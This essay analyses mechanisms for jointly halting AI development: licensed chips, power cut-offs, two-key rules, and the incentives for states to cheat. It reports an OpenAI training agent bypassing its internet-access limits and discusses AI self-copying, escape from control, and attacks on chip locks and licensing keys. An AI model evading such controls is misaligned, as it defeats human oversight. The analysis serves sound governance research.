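The least technical option is for each government to order the companies on its territory to stop. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the laws, institutions and equipment needed to do this. It could have several levels, because terrorists misusing AI would require a different response from an AI system that had escaped control. A pause of months or years would give time to prepare a longer moratorium. The United States might stop first, which would show that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate. If its lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

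Barnett and Scher leave most of the design open. In 2025 they were still asking who should control the switch, and whether an American president would have the legal power to halt AI development at a day's notice. The preparations that Scher and colleagues later proposed include exchanging the locations of large data centres. A procedure like this could start quickly, but each government would depend on the other to enforce it in its own country.

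Chips that need a licence would reduce that dependence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a rival can't reliably send a chip a signal to stop, because the chip's owner could block it. The chip therefore has to stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to continue.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security circuits into each chip, each performing a small operation that the chip cannot do without. The circuit generates a long random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs the number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computation. Every operation uses up some of this allowance, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. An owner can't reuse an old licence because the number is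 new each time. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100, and an attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the chip.

Several governments could share the power to sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it.

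A licensed chip stops only when its current licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. But with a week-long licence, a cluster of 100,000 chips performing 4 × 10^19 operations a second could do another 2.4 × 10^25 before it stopped, which is 24 times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. With a one-hour licence it could do only 1.4 × 10^23, but an hour's network failure would then stop every chip.

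Intel already sells something similar, licences that unlock extra functions on its chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A version that could withstand attack by a government is much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be common between 2032 and 2034. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, thought that some existing chips could support a software version within a year, but a skilled attacker would need to defeat only one mechanism.

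Governments that needed to act quickly could cut the electricity. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that states might, as a last resort, power off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Each government could put its own lock on the main circuit breakers, so that restoring power would take both keys. The host could still cut off the other side's lock, but inspectors would see that it had. Disconnecting a site only from outside networks would be less drastic. Customers could no longer use the models, and a model could not copy itself elsewhere, but training could continue inside the building.

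Any of these methods would be easier if the chips were in fewer places, which is one reason the MIRI draft calls for moving large groups of chips to declared sites. Barnett would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips. But having fewer sites would also make the chips easier for a rival to attack if it gave up on the agreement.

The table compares the four designs. The times are rough estimates.

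| | Who can trigger it | What stops | How fast | How a rival would notice a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed procedure | Each government, for its own companies | Whatever activities the agreement lists | Hours to days after the order | Inspections, satellites and spies |
| Licensed chips | Governments whose signatures the chips need | All licensed chips, including hidden ones | When the current licence expires | Chips running without a licence, which inspectors would have to find |
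| Power or network cut-off | Whoever holds the keys at the site | Everything at the site, or only its outside connections | Minutes | Broken seals, power meters and heat |
| Chips moved to monitored sites | The host government, with inspectors present | Everything at those sites | Hours, after months of moving chips | Cameras and resident inspectors |

Only the licensed chips would stop at an undeclared site, which is their main advantage, but chips made before the locks existed would keep running.

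### One key or two

A shared switch needs a rule about who can use it. Suppose the United States and China review the evidence independently, and each raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless situations and misses 10% of real dangers.

Suppose each power has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real danger, and that their errors are independent. If either power can stop all projects alone, one false alarm is enough to cause a wrongful shutdown, so the probability of one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. The switch fails in a real danger only if both powers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both must agree, a wrongful shutdown takes two false alarms, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the switch then fails if either power misses the danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

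Whether to let either side order a shutdown alone or require both to agree depends on how common real dangers are and how much worse a failure is than a wrongful shutdown. If 20 in 1,000 reviews involve a real danger, letting either side act alone prevents about 3.6 more failures than requiring both, but causes about 93 more wrongful shutdowns. The trade is worthwhile if a failure is more than about 26 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. Someone who expects a failure to end in human extinction would easily accept it, but a finance minister might not.

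Governments also have motives that the example leaves out. The side that is behind in AI has a reason to exaggerate dangers, and a side whose own project is in question has a reason to deny them. In the table, the motive to exaggerate raises one side's false alarm rate from 5% to 30%, and the motive to deny raises its miss rate from 10% to 50%.

| | Either side can stop all projects | Both must agree |
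|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shutdown, both honest | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Wrongful shutdown, one side exaggerating | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| Failure in a real danger, both honest | 1% | 19% |
| Failure in a real danger, one side in denial | 5% | 55% |

If either side can trigger a shutdown alone, it doesn't need the other to recognise the danger, but it could also invent a danger to force a shutdown. Requiring both to agree prevents this, but each side must then rely on the other to admit when its own project has gone wrong, which a government is least likely to do when it is close to winning.

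If a licensed chip needs both governments' signatures to keep running, either government can stop it by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, both have to refuse. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider both rules in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They liken a system in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI to a less explosive version of MAIM, and expect the trailing states to use it mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

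That leverage makes the switch a weapon. If China's armed forces relied on chips that needed an American signature, Washington could disable those chips in a crisis. Beijing might therefore attack first, or break the locks on its chips beforehand. A switch that stopped both countries' chips together would be less tempting to use, though it would still favour whichever side relied less on AI. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the system and then refuses to sign for everyone else's.

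One compromise would let either side stop all projects for a few days but require both to agree to anything longer. In the original example, wrongful stops would begin as often as they do when either side can order a stop alone, but nearly all would end within days. The two sides could use those days to show each other their evidence. The agreement would have to limit how often a government could order these short stops, or it could order one after another.

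### What happened to states that disarmed

Nuclear programmes show how long a shutdown can last and what governments get for accepting one. South Africa went furthest: President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of its six bombs in 1990. Engineers melted down the uranium parts and destroyed the designs, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme only in 1993. Inspectors then compared the remaining uranium with the production records and found no sign that any was missing. It is hard to say how much South Africa gained by disarming, because Western sanctions were ending as a result of the end of apartheid. The country has not tried to rebuild the bombs, and nobody has attacked it. But it had also lost most of its reasons for wanting them, since Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was over.

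Libya gave up a nuclear weapons programme that was still far from producing a bomb. Muammar Gaddafi announced the decision in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and the next month American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents. In return, Washington lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels captured and killed him. North Korea's government publicly cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

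In 2007 North Korea also agreed to a shutdown that it could reverse. It would disable its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and political concessions. Workers removed equipment, and in June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October. But the two sides could not agree on how to verify what North Korea had declared, and in April 2009 it expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear bomb the next month, and by November it said that it had finished extracting plutonium from 8,000 fuel rods. In 2013 it restarted the reactor, using a different cooling system in place of the tower.

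Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed the core vessel from its reactor at Arak and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the United States and Europe lifted many of their sanctions within days. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran had kept its surplus centrifuges in storage, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The reactor was still not running when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Iran may have left it off because it needed the reactor less, but putting centrifuges back into use was certainly easier than replacing a reactor core.

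A powered-down data centre is much more like the stored centrifuges than the concrete-filled Arak core, because its owner can switch the chips back on within hours and continue training from the last saved copy of the model. An AI equivalent of filling the core would be destroying the chips, or the factories that make them.

The rewards for shutting down could also disappear. Libya and Iran made concessions that outsiders could see, in return for policies that a later leader could change. A government therefore has a reason to prefer a reversible shutdown, so that it can restart its projects if its rival breaks a promise. The United States and China would keep their nuclear weapons, so neither would be as exposed as Gaddafi was.

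### Hacked keys, idle services and copied models

A switch that can stop most of the world's AI would be an obvious target. Petrie considers two attacks on the licensing keys: copying them, which would let a thief issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy, which would disable the chips for good. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more copies to steal. Petrie would therefore require several parties to cooperate before anyone could use a key, and would give different batches of chips different keys, so that a theft unlocked only some of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also identifies forged licences as a danger. Barnett and Scher worry that an AI pursuing its own goals might use the switch against other AI systems.

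Neither government would want to rely on a lock the other had made. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if they disagree. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to unlock the chip. But either manufacturer might be able to lock it by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the lock could again be used as a weapon. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no lock is likely to keep out a determined state forever.

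The economic objection will grow stronger with time. Barnett expects societies to become more dependent on AI, and investors to bet heavily on further progress. Powering off the chips would halt the training of new models and also prevent hospitals and banks from using existing ones. A government might therefore hesitate to power them off even in a real emergency, and its rival would know that.

A narrower switch would be less disruptive. Licences could restrict only large training runs, or the agreement could separate research chips from those that provide everyday services. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a minimum of computing that no government could switch off, such as small computations and approved uses of models already known to be safe, but they admit that this would be very hard to build into early versions. It would also leave a gap if the danger came from an existing model doing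 AI research.

Shutting down training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Training spreads copies of a model over many chips and saves others along the way. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because even an honest government could not prove that it had erased every copy. A model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on a cluster of a few chips. If it could also copy itself and find new computers, stopping it might require measures as extreme as shutting down the internet, and Barnett doubts that even those would be certain to work. This seriously limits any off-switch and strengthens MIRI's case for an early halt.

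### What the leader and the follower would lose

A shutdown that treats both sides alike can still hurt one more than the other. If only training stops, the country ahead keeps its better models and the other loses its chance to catch up. If every chip stops, the country with more chips and more businesses built on them loses more.

Aarne and Petrie describe a bargain that the leader might prefer, in which it would continue its research but promise not to build anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The follower has good reason to refuse, because by the time an unexpected weapon appeared, the follower would probably be too weak to enforce the promise. This is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

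The leader could instead share its models during the shutdown. Aarne and Petrie think that secure chips might let another state use a model privately without being able to copy its weights, and that the leader could make this access impossible to withdraw. The follower would then have something to lose by restarting its own projects. In July 2026 a Brookings commentary argued that American talks with China should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no arms-control deal and no discussion of export controls or access to American models. Those limits would rule out the kind of concession that could make a shutdown acceptable to China, though they may be realistic given the present relationship.

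### When one side restarts

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when breaking an agreement would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The side that breaks the agreement first can expect

value of winning × chance of avoiding a catastrophe × chance that the first to restart wins.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the first to restart has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. A government that values winning this highly is therefore tempted by a fairly small head start, unless it also thinks the race is very dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is one in three, its threshold rises to 75%.

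The length of the head start depends on how soon the other side notices and can respond. Suppose both countries have switched off their data centres and inspectors live at the sites. If China restarts, the United States might know within a day and restart its own chips the day after. In this case, being able to restart quickly makes cheating less attractive, because the victim can restart quickly too.

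Chip licences could slow the victim's response to cheating. If China got around the locks on its chips, American companies might have to wait while engineers worked out how to unlock theirs. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on quick detection would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. They make an exception if a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

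If their preferred kind of agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use, and perhaps several years of new ideas to try on them. The race could then be faster than it was before the shutdown. A shutdown that destroyed chips would reduce this danger, but neither side would accept it easily.

### The companies' pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

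OpenAI stopped much more in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools.

These pauses show that a company can halt important training at short notice and survive the delay. A government order could use the same internal controls. Companies can also buy tools for stopping AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials agents need and can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account.

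But each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long, and its competitors were free to carry on. The pauses did not depend on a rival's promise to stop, so nobody needed inspectors. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. In a joint shutdown between states, Beijing would need a way to check what OpenAI had stopped, and the agreement would have to settle whether Beijing had any say in when training resumed.
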